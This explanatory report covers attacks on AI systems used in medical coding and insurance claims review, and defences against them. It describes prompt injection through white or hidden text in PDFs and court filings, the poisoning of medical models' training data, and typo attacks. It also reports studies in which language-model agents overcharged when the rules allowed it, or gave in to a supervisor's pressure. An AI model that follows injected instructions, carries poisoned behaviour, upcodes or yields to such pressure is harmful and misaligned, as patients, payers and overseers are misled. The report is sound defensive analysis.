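In Raja and Tuwani's test, about three of the model's top five codes were right before the attack, and about two after 30 typos. The average summary had some 1,400 words, so the attack altered about 2% of them. Typos in randomly chosen words did little harm. Ordinary typing errors would probably do even less, because the random comparison, as Raja and Tuwani describe it, still used the most damaging typo for each word.

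The typos worked because the network had a fixed vocabulary. It replaced every word that appeared fewer than three times in the training summaries with the same "unknown" marker. Misspelling "tracheostomy" therefore had much the same effect as deleting it.

### Why the typos would not have paid

Raja and Tuwani tried to make the network less accurate, not to add a particular code or raise a payment. In one of their examples, ten typos put acute posthemorrhagic anemia (now coded as D62) in the network's top five codes for a patient whose coders had not assigned it. But the same typos pushed out three correct codes, including one for mechanical ventilation, which can raise a hospital's payment far more than anemia does. In another example, ten typos raised the top-5 precision from 0.2 to 0.8.

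The attack also required the correct codes and the network's internal values. It misspelled up to 30 words in a note, many of them important medical terms. A coder who checked the proposed codes against the note would see the errors.

A hospital also has little reason to trick its own coding software, because a coder can enter D62 on a claim if the hospital wants it there. A relevant question, from Finlayson's FAQ, is whether the person who sends data to a model wants a different result from the person who runs it. That could happen when a doctor's pay depends on visit levels assigned by an employer's software, or when a hospital sends records to an insurer's language model. Nobody has published a test of either case with altered but truthful notes.

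The network in this test is also long out of date. The US stopped using ICD-9 for billing in 2015, and the test covered only 50 codes. Newer networks such as PLM-ICD split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces instead of discarding them. Raja and Tuwani expected typos to disrupt these newer systems too, but did not test any of them.

### Attacks on fraud detectors

Most fraud models take codes and amounts as input, so typos in a note do not reach them. In *Sequence embeddings help to identify fraudulent cases in healthcare insurance*, Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2019) tested one such model on 381,013 outpatient bills from an international health insurer. The model scored each bill using its list of treatments and details such as the patient's age and the doctor's specialty.

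Adding a single randomly chosen treatment to the bills barely affected accuracy, but adding one chosen for its effect on the score reduced accuracy sharply, especially for a neural network. Models based on decision trees lost less accuracy.

This is the closest published test to real claims review, but the word "fraud" is misleading. The insurer labelled a bill fraudulent whenever a clerk corrected the final amount, which happened for about 2% of bills and could have innocent causes. The added treatment is also a false entry unless the patient received it, so an attacker using this approach would replace one false claim with another that the model is less likely to flag.

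*Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2020) compared several attacks on data from the same insurer. The strongest reduced a simple classifier's accuracy by 92 percentage points, but it changed about 46% of the code sequence. A bill with nearly half its entries changed describes different care, so this does not meet the definition of a small change.

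Pang and Li (2025) report a 99% success rate in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, but their 1,000 records include vehicle claim values, so the data appear to come from car insurance.

### Language models, typos and invented codes

Modern language models tolerate misspellings better than the 2020 network, though not perfectly. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in earlier research, even minor misspellings lowered the scores of both small and large models, though larger models were less affected. Irrelevant sentences can also mislead language models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that models react differently to realistic typing errors than to random letter changes, so a test with random errors may not predict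 how a model handles real notes.

Tests of medical language models have mostly used questions with a known answer. *CLINIC* (2025) compared 13 models' answers to medical questions before and after subtle misleading changes. Medical models held up well and proprietary models moderately. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) tests whether changes in spelling and wording affect answers to medical exam questions. It cites earlier work in which small differences in clinical terms led models to misjudge the severity of a disease. Such errors would matter in billing because severity sets the DRG tier. But an exam question has a handful of possible answers, while a coder chooses from tens of thousands of codes, many of them closely related. Accuracy on exam questions is therefore weak evidence of how stable a list of codes would be.

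Papers on coding systems do use the words "robust" and "adversarial", but for other things:

- Nassar and colleagues use "robustness" to mean that Oracle's visit-level software gives repeatable results.
- In *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025), it means that a coding model also works on notes from a second hospital.
- Xi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking barriers in ICD classification with a robust graph neural network*, use "adversarial learning" as a training method.

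A hospital that buys coding software described as robust should therefore ask whether anyone has tried to mislead it.

In *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, Lee and Lindsey (2024) mixed fake ICD codes with real ones and asked eight language models to name only the real ones. GPT-4 ignored the fake codes 36% of the time, and the other seven models never did. When they asked the models to point out the fake codes, the best score was 45%.

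The models tested were from January 2024, and the test has a flaw. A sample question in the paper presents codes that begin with A12 as real, but ICD-10 has no such category, so a model that refused to name them would have been right.

Invented codes are also easy to stop, because a program can look each one up in the official list. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) gave 33 models the results of a code search and asked them to choose from a set of primary care codes. Most models then invented almost no codes. Payers already reject invalid codes on claims. A fake code could still mislead a language model that summarises a record, if nothing checks the codes in the text.

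The harder problem is a real code for a condition the patient does not have. A lookup will accept it.

### Poisoned training data

The best medical test of data poisoning is in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025). It used 1,200 patient notes from MIMIC-III, 1,000 for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 200 for testing. In the poisoned training data, the answers recommended a dangerous pair of drugs, advised against the Covid-19 vaccine or ordered unnecessary scans. The figures below are for GPT-4o.

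| Recommendation in the test notes | Trained on clean answers | Trained on poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on standard medical exams, so a hospital that relied on these scores would not notice the poisoning. The model trained to order unnecessary scans answered 81.5% of the questions in one exam correctly, compared with 80.2% for its clean counterpart. Newer models were no safer than older ones. GPT-4 failed almost completely when the researchers asked it to tell the poisoned answers from the clean ones.

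Unnecessary scans are also billable, so this attack could make money as well as harm patients. But these models were trained only on poisoned answers, and poisoning a smaller share of them had less effect. The attacker would need to control much of the training data, so a dishonest vendor is a more plausible attacker than an outsider who slips in a few records. The researchers did not test coding, but a model trained on a hospital's inflated claims could go wrong in a similar way. F1 might not reveal the problem if it were measured against inflated claims, because the same errors would count as correct.

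### Correcting the spelling

Spelling correction is the most direct defense against typos. Raja and Tuwani suggest using a dictionary built from clinical documents and medical literature, or a program that matches an unknown word to the most similar known word in that context. They expect a dictionary to reduce the damage but not eliminate it.

Correcting misspellings can also introduce errors. "Hypotension" (low blood pressure) and "hypertension" (high blood pressure) are spelled so similarly that a corrector can change a misspelling of one into the other. A safer system would keep the original text, show the correction to the coder, and flag the note if the correction changes a code. These measures do not help against correctly spelled words that mislead the model.

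A broader version of the same idea is to paraphrase the whole note, run both versions and compare the codes. Yang and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduced the attack success rate by an average of 43 percentage points for their poisoned GPT-4o, but by only 17 for their poisoned Llama 3.3, an open model. When they included paraphrases in the poisoned training data, the reduction shrank to 10 points for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama. A paraphrase could also drop a word that affects the code, such as "acute", so differing codes are a reason for a person to check the note but don't prove there was an attack.

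### Training on altered examples

In adversarial training, developers add altered inputs to the training data with the correct answers. They might train a coding model on thousands of notes with misspelled diagnoses so that it learns to code them correctly. Fursov and colleagues recommended a version of this in 2019 for fraud detection, along with keeping the model secret.

Adversarial training protects best against changes like those in the training data. *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (2020) describes altered sequences that still fooled models after adversarial training and that detection programs missed. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2019 that general defences also made models noticeably less accurate on ordinary inputs. For a coding model, that could mean accepting more errors on thousands of unaltered notes to prevent an attack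 that nobody has yet reported.

Keeping a model secret is a weak defence by itself, because in the image experiments, changes designed using one model often misled another. Secrecy also makes it harder for patients, doctors and regulators to find out why an insurer refused a claim.

### Checking the note against other data

A typo in a discharge summary does not alter the laboratory results, drug orders or transfusion records, so software can compare a proposed code with those records before adding it to the claim. For D62, it could check whether the patient's hemoglobin fell, whether staff ordered extra blood counts, and whether the patient received iron or blood. If none of these happened, the software could send the code to a person for review.

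This check works without predicting how an attacker might change the text, and it also catches ordinary mistakes. But it can confirm only what the records contain. A small fall in hemoglobin after surgery will appear in the laboratory results whether or not it affected care, so the check would pass many of the anemia codes that auditors dispute.

Finlayson and colleagues proposed storing a digital fingerprint of an image or file when staff first create it, then comparing that fingerprint with the version that reaches the model. A mismatch shows that someone changed the file. A mismatch in a note is weaker evidence of tampering because doctors legitimately correct and add to notes, so the hospital would also need a log of who made each change and why. A fingerprint cannot detect a statement that was false when the doctor first wrote it, or a patch that someone placed on a camera lens before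 taking the picture.

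## Hidden instructions in documents that a model reads

A language model takes instructions in ordinary language, and the records, appeal letters and scanned attachments it processes are also in ordinary language. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone places text in such a document so that the model treats it as an instruction. A misspelled word could change the 2020 coding network's predictions, but nobody could give that network instructions through a discharge summary.

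### How a document can act as an instruction

Suppose an insurer's software checks a request for an expensive arthritis drug, and the insurer's policy requires the patient to have tried two cheaper drugs first. The software puts together one long text for the model:

1. The insurer's instructions, which tell the model to compare the record with the policy.
2. The policy.
3. The doctor's letter and the attached records, which a program has extracted from a PDF.

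The model processes all of this as a single sequence. Markers can show where each part begins, but the lawyers Bush and Gray (2026) explain in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that no reliable barrier in the model's design makes it treat the third part only as data. Models are trained to give the operator's instructions priority, but they don't always do so. If the letter contains a sentence addressed to the reviewing software, that sentence then competes with the insurer's instructions.

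A person looking at the page may not see a hidden instruction. A PDF can contain white letters on a white background or type too small to notice, and a program that extracts the text collects them with everything else. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes two AI assistants that received an algebra quiz with an extra problem that existed only in the file's text, and both solved it. Scans can also carry hidden instructions, because some models process images. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists encoded characters, blank space, file metadata and images as possible hiding places.

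An injection differs from the typo attack, and from other ways of influencing a reviewer, in what changes the model's answer:

| What the sender does | Are the medical facts true? | Why the answer changes | What a careful human reader would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a persuasive, honest letter | Yes | The letter presents the facts that the policy asks for | Nothing wrong |
| Misspells words on purpose | Yes | The model fails to recognise a word | Odd spelling |
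| States something false | No | The model accepts it as evidence | Nothing, without other records to compare |
| Injects an instruction | Possibly | The model follows text addressed to it | The instruction, if it is visible |

Software can also write honest prior authorization letters. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), models wrote them from a patient's diagnosis and full treatment history, including the dose, duration and outcome of each earlier drug. Such a letter is meant to win approval, but it would persuade a nurse for the same reasons it would persuade a model, whereas an instruction to the software gives a nurse no reason to approve anything.

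Some researchers also count false statements written like clinical notes as "prompt injection". Their success rates therefore combine cases where the model followed an inserted instruction with cases where its output relied on false information, and these need different defences.

### Where outside text enters

| Step | Text from outside | Who might have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and coding | Notes copied from other systems, referral letters, patient messages | Other providers, patients |
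| Prior authorization | Request letter, chart pages, faxes | The requesting clinic or its software |
| Claims review | The chart that the payer asks for | The hospital |
| Appeal | Appeal letter, further records, journal articles | Providers, patients or their software |

Text can pass through several of these steps without anyone checking it closely. KFF notes that AI-written visit summaries enter the health record automatically and move between systems, and that patients can also use AI to write appeals.

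The risk is greatest where the document's writer and the model's operator want different results, as in the last three rows. In principle, an insurer could also be the attacker, because a hospital's appeal-writing software may process the insurer's denial letter.

Ambient scribes are another point of attack. HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) reports that the security company's researchers found an attack on a widely used scribe in under two hours. The attack combined a hidden injection with a flaw in the program that produced the scribe's PDFs. HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks, and its report is not about billing.

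### Tests on medical tasks

The most widely reported medical test, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, December 2025), simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a chatbot, covering 12 scenarios and three small commercial models. In half of them, a program secretly added text to one of the patient's messages, either tailored to the patient's situation or citing invented studies and guidelines. The chatbot then recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without the added text. In a smaller trial of three leading 2025 models, including GPT-5, hidden text led the models to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 attempts.

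The added text arrived inside the user's own message, which a chatbot is supposed to act on. An insurer's model receives a letter as material to assess, so the 94.4% figure may overstate the danger for claims review. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compared attacks in the two positions. Of its 9,697 cases, 644 contain an attack in the user's question and 582 contain one in a document supplied to help answer it. The tasks were dosing, triage, applying guidelines and explaining medical information. Another model graded each answer for harm from 0 to 4.

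Without any defence, attacks in the question produced severely harmful answers (grade 3 or 4) in 64% to 99% of cases, depending on which of 13 models answered. Attacks in a document did so in 2% to 64% of cases, but produced at least moderately harmful answers in 53% to 92%. All these rates are probably too high, because the researchers counted an attack as harmful whenever the grading model's output was unreadable, as 27% of its outputs were.

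Tests of models that give medical advice could also understate the risk for claims review. Safety training teaches models not to give dangerous advice, and one of the small models in the JAMA study refused to recommend thalidomide every time. Approving a knee operation does not look dangerous, so that training gives an insurer little protection.

Some companies have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested whether this helps against injected text. They ended each record with a passage arguing for a wrong answer to a medical exam question. Up to 61% of the answers that had been correct changed to the attacker's choice. A team built on Llama 3.3 did worse than the single model (61% against 52%) because every member read the same injected passage. An insurer that has a second model check the first would have the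 same problem if both worked from the same file.

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) covers a setting closer to a claims file, in which the attacker wrote in the free-text fields of a patient's visit record and the output was a medical report. Across 500 attack trials with five models, a redesigned system that gave each model only the data and tools it needed cut the success rate of these attacks from 42% to 25%. The success rate of attacks through reference records that the system searched fell from 31% to 10%. Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the Covid-19 diagnosis in the report. Limiting access stopped the model from leaking data or misusing tools, but attackers could still change the diagnosis, which is what a billing attack would target.

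### A test on approval decisions

Unlike these studies, *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) asked a model to decide payments, though the requests concerned refunds, household insurance, banking and university matters instead of medical bills. The researchers wrote 130 requests that clearly failed the written criteria because each lacked one item, such as a receipt. The model received the criteria, a fact sheet labelled as verified, and a note from the customer labelled as unverified.

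Insults, emotional appeals and arguments barely changed the decisions. A false statement that filled the gap, such as a claim to have attached the receipt, often worked, especially when the customer sent it in reply to a denial. The table gives the share of requests each model wrongly approved. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the case before answering. The last column gives the results when the researchers added an instruction that everything the customer writes is unverified.

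| Model | Reasoning | False statement in a new request | Same statement after a denial | After a denial, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Off | 39.2% | 85.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | On | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Off | 19.6% | 36.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off | 8.6% | 44.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | On | 3.0% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
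| Seed-2.0-Mini | Off | 36.2% | 80.3% | 58.7% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | On | 46.7% | 95.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | On | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |

These statements are lies rather than instructions. The closest thing to an injection in the test was a forged message in which a supervisor said the request was already approved. Seed with reasoning on approved 42.1% of such requests, but the message had almost no effect on the other models.

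The result matters for medical appeals, which follow a denial. An insurer that tests its model only on first requests could miss most of the weakness. Telling the model to disregard everything the provider wrote would leave it with little to judge, because the provider's chart is usually the main evidence and a medical reviewer rarely has a complete verified fact sheet. The insurer can check some facts independently, for example by searching its own pharmacy claims for the cheaper drugs the patient reportedly tried.

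GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model in the test, made no wrong approvals, which suggests that better models reduce the problem, though they may not remove it. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The tasks were not medical. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker would succeed about once in 200 attempts. A large hospital sends far more than 200 documents, although each failed attempt would leave evidence in the insurer's files.

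### Hidden text in courts and journals

Searches of research papers, news and the wider web up to December 2026 found no confirmed case of a hidden instruction in a real claim or prior-authorization file. This is weak evidence that none exists, because claim files are confidential and an insurer that never compares a file's text with the visible page would not notice a hidden instruction.

Courts have confirmed cases of hidden instructions in filings. In August 2026 a Connecticut judge, Walter Spader, sanctioned a man who represented himself in a lawsuit against a bariatric surgery company. Bush and Gray report that the man's motions contained white text telling any AI that processed them to side with him. Spader noticed odd white space while reading the motions on paper. He withdrew the man's right to file electronically and compared the hidden text to a private message to the court that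 the other side could neither see nor answer. Masnick (2026) reports in *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, on the blog Techdirt, that the man responded by hiding more text. In May 2026 a Brazilian tribunal fined two lawyers 10% of the value of their claim for hidden instructions aimed at the court's AI system.

The Connecticut judge treated the hidden text as deliberate, unlike the fabricated citations that careless lawyers copy from chatbots. A hospital would also struggle to explain white text addressed to an insurer's software as a mistake, though it can defend an aggressive code as a reading of the guidelines. The white text would be strong evidence that the hospital acted "knowingly" under the False Claims Act. A provider willing to take that risk could instead state a false fact, which is harder to detect and looks more like an error.

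Academic publishing resembles claims review in that an interested party submits a document and a reviewer gives a verdict on it. According to Search Engine Journal, people found preprints in July 2025 containing hidden prompts that told AI reviewers to be positive. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*. They gave three small commercial models one sound version of a urology paper and three versions with deliberate flaws, and hid a sentence of praise in white text. Recommendations to accept rose from 0% to nearly 100%, and one model's average score rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 5.

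The hidden sentence also reduced the share of reviews that identified every flaw from 18.9% to 8.5%. The equivalent for a claim would be a model that approves the request without mentioning the missing test result, so its summary gives a human reviewer no reason to look further.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found that hidden instructions clearly affected most models but had no effect on some, and that many models leaned toward acceptance even without hidden text. Hidden text can also have a defensible purpose. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* describes instructions that make an AI-written review include a telltale phrase, so that editors can spot reviewers who did not write their own. An insurer that finds hidden text should therefore find out what it does before accusing anyone.

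### Extracting only visible text

The simplest defence against invisible instructions is to give the model only what a person can see. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes such a step for grant applications. The software records a digital fingerprint of the original file, separates the visible text from metadata, comments and hidden layers, and passes only the visible text to the model. It logs anything suspicious instead of silently deleting it, so that an auditor can later compare what the applicant sent with what the model received. The paper does not report tests of how much this helps.

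Hidden instructions are harder to detect in medical files. Scanners often add an invisible text layer to make pages searchable, and Bush and Gray warn that such layers are legitimate. A claims reviewer who rejected every file with hidden text would reject many ordinary faxes. A better check is whether the hidden text matches the page image. Searching for commands is also less useful in medicine than in grant applications, because clinical notes are full of commands, such as "stop aspirin before surgery".

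Extraction does nothing about instructions or false statements in plain view, and nobody may read page 140 of a chart.

### Separating instructions from data

Developers can tell the model which part of the text is the document and warn it not to follow any instructions there. Sakib and colleagues compared several versions of this defence with other defences. The figures are the share of correct answers that an attack changed to the attacker's choice, for a team of agents built on each of two models.

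| Defence | Qwen3.8 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Markers around the record | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| A warning in the instructions | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Repeating the task after the record | 25.7% | 55.5% |
| A program that finds and removes injected text (PromptArmor) | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Training the model to resist (Meta-SecAlign) | Not tested | 54.7% |
| Checking clinical judgments against findings | 3.7% | 7.4% |

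Markers did not help, and a warning helped only Qwen. Even the best existing defence often missed a note that attributed the wrong answer to a team of specialists, because the note contained no command and read like ordinary clinical writing.

The last row shows the researchers' own method. One model sorts the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgment supports the system's decision, a model checks each judgment against the findings alone and removes any that the findings do not support. The system then decides again. The method works because a model that followed an injected passage rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases when asked to check it separately. The method barely changed accuracy on records without an attack.

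In a claim, the method would remove "the patient meets all criteria for surgery" if the examination results did not support it. It would probably miss an invented examination result, since it uses those results as its evidence.

### Training models to resist

Model developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input marked as data. Meta-SecAlign, the best-known open model of this kind, gave little protection to Sakib and colleagues' team of Llama models and lowered the team's accuracy on unattacked cases from 81.4% to 61.9%.

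Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, give two reasons why that training falls short. It used weak, unvarying attacks. It also penalised the new model for moving too far from the original, including on documents with injections, where the original obeys the attacker. They replaced that reference point with an ideal model that satisfies

P<sub>ideal</sub>(answer | document with injection) = P<sub>original</sub>(answer | same document without it).

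The ideal model answers as the original model would have if nobody had tampered with the document. Nobody has such a model, but developers create the injected training documents from clean ones, so they can calculate its answers by running the original model on the clean copies. The researchers also trained on strong attacks that another model had refined over many attempts.

On simulated office tasks, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded in 8.8% of tasks against the new model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The new model showed no noticeable loss of ability on ordinary tasks. However, an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the injected task. The test did not measure whether a false clinical statement could sway a coverage decision, and it did not include medical records.

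### Limiting the model to structured answers

An insurer can restrict a model to fixed fields, such as yes or no for each condition in a policy. This prevents an injection from making the model send data elsewhere or write something unexpected, but the model can still make a wrong decision because "approve" is a permitted answer. The reviewers in Yao and colleagues' test could return only a decision and a one-sentence reason, and many still approved requests they should have denied.

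A stricter design takes the decision away from the model. For the arthritis drug, the model would list each earlier drug with its dates and the page that mentions it. A fixed program would then apply the two-drug rule and compare the list with the insurer's pharmacy claims. The model's output would have no approval field for a hidden instruction to change. The attacker would have to make the model invent two drugs, and the page references and pharmacy claims would show that they were invented. None of these studies tested such a design on claims.

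### Human review of denials and unusual approvals

Requiring a person to make every denial protects patients from a model's mistakes, but it does not stop a provider from hiding instructions meant to win approval. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* reports that Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, and that researchers see a case for automating the clear approvals. If a plan automated approvals at that rate, people would review about 7,000 of every 100,000 requests and none of the approvals, including any that hidden text had produced.

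Checking a random 2% of approvals would require 1,860 reviews and would probably miss a handful of manipulated files. Reviewers would find more by starting with files whose hidden text does not match the page, approvals that conflict with the insurer's own records, and requests that the model approves only when it has the cover letter.

The reviewer also has to open the original document. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in discharge letters so that a model would summarise them reassuringly and leave out the patient's disease. Two physicians who read only the model's answers flagged almost none of these omissions, because the summaries were fluent and contained nothing false. An insurer's nurse who sees only a summary would have the same difficulty.

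Hauke and colleagues then used a second model to translate the first model's internal activity into plain language, and a third model to check the translation for signs of manipulation. This method caught 49 of 50 omissions with one kind of hidden instruction and 45 of 50 with another, compared with 2 and 1 from the answers alone. It was much weaker against instructions to recommend a particular drug. With the most covert version, the first model recommended the drug in all 50 cases, and the third model flagged only 7.

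## How providers and payers adapt to each other's software

Providers can influence a payer's software by learning what it rewards and changing their notes or codes to match, without hiding instructions in a file. Researchers call this strategic gaming. The added text may be false, or it may be true but included only to increase payment. Payers then change their rules, and providers adapt again.

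### When changing a note is worth the cost

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model gaming as a contest between two players. The first publishes a rule f that accepts an input (+1) or rejects it (−1). The second, whose true facts are x, can report y instead at a cost of c(x, y), and picks the y with the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y).

The first player sets the rule for accepting reports and wants it to still give the right answer for the original facts after everyone has responded. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection to the second player, who therefore changes the report only if an acceptable version costs less than 2. In one example, a school favours children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Parents who know this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

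Suppose an insurer's software scores each visit note for complexity, and the insurer pays for level 4, which is $30 more than level 3, if the score reaches a threshold. The table uses invented numbers for 300 visits. Adding a point to the score is much easier for clinics with an AI scribe than for doctors who type their own notes.

| Visits (100 of each) | Correct level | Score | Cost per extra point | Level paid, threshold 6 | Threshold 8 | Threshold 11 |
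|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, full note, scribe | 4 | 8 | $5 | 4 | 4 | 4, after $15 of extra text |
| Complex, brief note, typed | 4 | 6 | $20 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Routine, scribe | 3 | 4 | $5 | 4, after $10 of extra text | 4, after $20 of extra text | 3 |

At a threshold of 6, the clinics with routine visits spend $10 on extra text to gain $30. The insurer notices the spending and raises the threshold to 8. These clinics now spend $20 and still profit. The doctors with brief notes would have to spend $40 to gain $30, so they accept level 3 for visits that deserve level 4.

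The insurer now pays the wrong amount for 200 visits instead of 100. But its total spending is the same as if it paid every visit correctly, because the $3,000 it underpays cancels the $3,000 it overpays. An insurer that looked only at totals would conclude that the new threshold worked.

A threshold of 11 makes padding unprofitable for routine visits, but even well-documented complex visits then need extra text. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost that deserving cases would have to bear to get the right answer. Here it rises from zero to $20 and then $57.50 per complex visit. The paper proves that, for a broad class of costs, any rule that outperforms the best rule that ignores gaming must raise this burden. It also shows that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, such as the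 doctors without a scribe in this example.

Keeping the rule secret helps an insurer only for a while. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, and a clinic that bills thousands of visits can see which claims the insurer reduces.

A payer could instead look for the organisations most willing to game the system. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) do this for diagnosis reporting in Medicare in *Who's Gaming the System?*. They show that reported rates alone are misleading, because a plan that reports more illness may exaggerate less. In their example, one plan reports a diagnosis for 10% of its members when the true rate is 5%, and another reports 14% when the true rate is 12%.

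One method estimates what different organisations would have reported for the same patients and ranks them by the difference. On Medicare claims, the ranking correlated with how common for-profit providers were, a factor that other researchers suspect of driving upcoding. However, the model assumes that nobody reports too few diagnoses, so it would also treat a plan as upcoding for recording real conditions that others miss.

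### How coding software drifts towards what pays

Coding software can start to exploit a payer's rules even if nobody at the hospital or the vendor intends it. No one appears to have published a test of this on a commercial coding product, but the mechanisms are simple.

Suppose the software estimates a 30% chance that a chart supports D62, the anemia code from the bowel surgery example. It leaves the code out if its developers reward it for correct codes, but adds it if they reward it for money collected, because the hospital keeps the $5,198 unless a payer reviews the chart.

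Developers may also train the software on records of which claims payers accepted or denied. Payers read few charts, so payment is poor evidence that a code is right, and the software learns the payers' habits along with the coding rules. If one insurer often removes D62 and another never checks it, the software may learn to propose the code only for the second insurer's patients, even when the charts are alike. It may also stop proposing a correct code that an insurer wrongly denies.

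Instructing a language model to find the highest code that the note supports can raise a clinic's payments without asking for a false code, because many visits fit more than one code, as the disagreements in Oracle's test of visit levels showed. Suppose 300 of 1,000 visits could be level 3 or level 4, and coders without the instruction choose level 4 for half of them. The instruction would move the other 150 up to level 4, adding $4,500, and the clinic could defend each code individually.

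Competition also pushes vendors to support higher codes, according to Dai and colleagues. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, now gives away an AI scribe, so rivals have to compete on what their products do after transcription. In its July 2025 funding announcement, Ambience advertised that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance".

The best experimental evidence on revenue targets comes from a simulated hospital. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) programmed the hospital's staff to upcode, turn away or delay patients, or change their own effort when incentives made this worthwhile. A language model then repeatedly edited the hospital's rules, and a program kept the versions that scored best.

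When the score was profit alone, the upcoding rate rose from 76% to 81%, but funds rose by less than 1%. When the score also penalised upcoding and harm to patients, the best rules produced no upcoding and left the hospital with about 75% as much money as the profit-seeking hospital. One of the starting rule sets already produced no upcoding and nearly the same funds as these best rules, so the search mostly refined a design that the researchers had supplied.

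In the same simulation, audits reduced upcoding but more than doubled the staff's selection of easier patients. A payer that measured only coding accuracy would have missed the increase. The simulated staff follow formulas that the researchers wrote, so the results depend on those assumptions and do not predict how much a real hospital would change.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a paper on financial markets, argues in an appendix that if hospitals' software exploits vague billing rules, insurers' software trained on the resulting claims will learn to deny more. Products trained on similar data may also make the same errors, so bills could rise at many hospitals at once, as could denials at many insurers. Testing each product separately would not detect this. The paper presents the billing case only as theory.

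### Language models with money at stake

Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, play the sellers and buyers of an expert service in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. As in medicine or car repair, only the seller knew what the buyer needed. Half the problems were small and half were big. A cheap treatment solved only the small ones, and an expensive treatment solved both. In the unregulated version, the seller could charge the high price for either treatment. Charging the high price for the cheap treatment is equivalent to upcoding.

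Sellers cheated when the rules allowed it, whether they had no stated goal or were told to pursue their own interest. They kept trying over 16 rounds, and letting buyers recognise a seller who had cheated them made little difference. Cheating almost disappeared when the researchers told sellers to care about total welfare. Sellers told to avoid unequal outcomes also rarely left a problem unsolved, but they gave unnecessary treatment much more often.

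This was an abstract game between "Player A" and "Player B", with no medical record and no law against false claims, so it does not show that a coding model would falsify a bill. But it suggests that a vendor cannot assume a model will code honestly just because its instructions never mention revenue.

Models resisted outside pressure much better in a test with professional rules. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, asked nine models to estimate account balances for a fictional auditor. The client explained a shortfall with two items, but the documents supported only one, so each case had a single correct estimate. Someone then disputed the model's estimate without offering new evidence.

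- When the client's finance chief asked for a lower figure, the estimate fell in only 2 of 371 trials.
- When the finance chief also hinted at a job for the auditor, the models referred the matter to a more senior person in 611 of 742 trials.
- When the audit partner, the auditor's own boss, asked for a lower figure, two models with downloadable weights complied in 38 of 38 and 43 of 48 trials.
- The six OpenAI and Anthropic models lowered their estimates in only 10 of 538 trials when the partner or a colleague asked.

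The partner's role is the closest parallel to a hospital's role in billing, because a hospital chooses its coding software and gives it instructions. The two models that gave in are small enough for a clinic to run on its own computers. The stronger models' results may still be too reassuring, because a client's opinion is plainly not evidence under auditing standards, and the models diverged most where the standards left room for judgment, as the rules for visit levels often do.

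### Cigna's visit-level reductions

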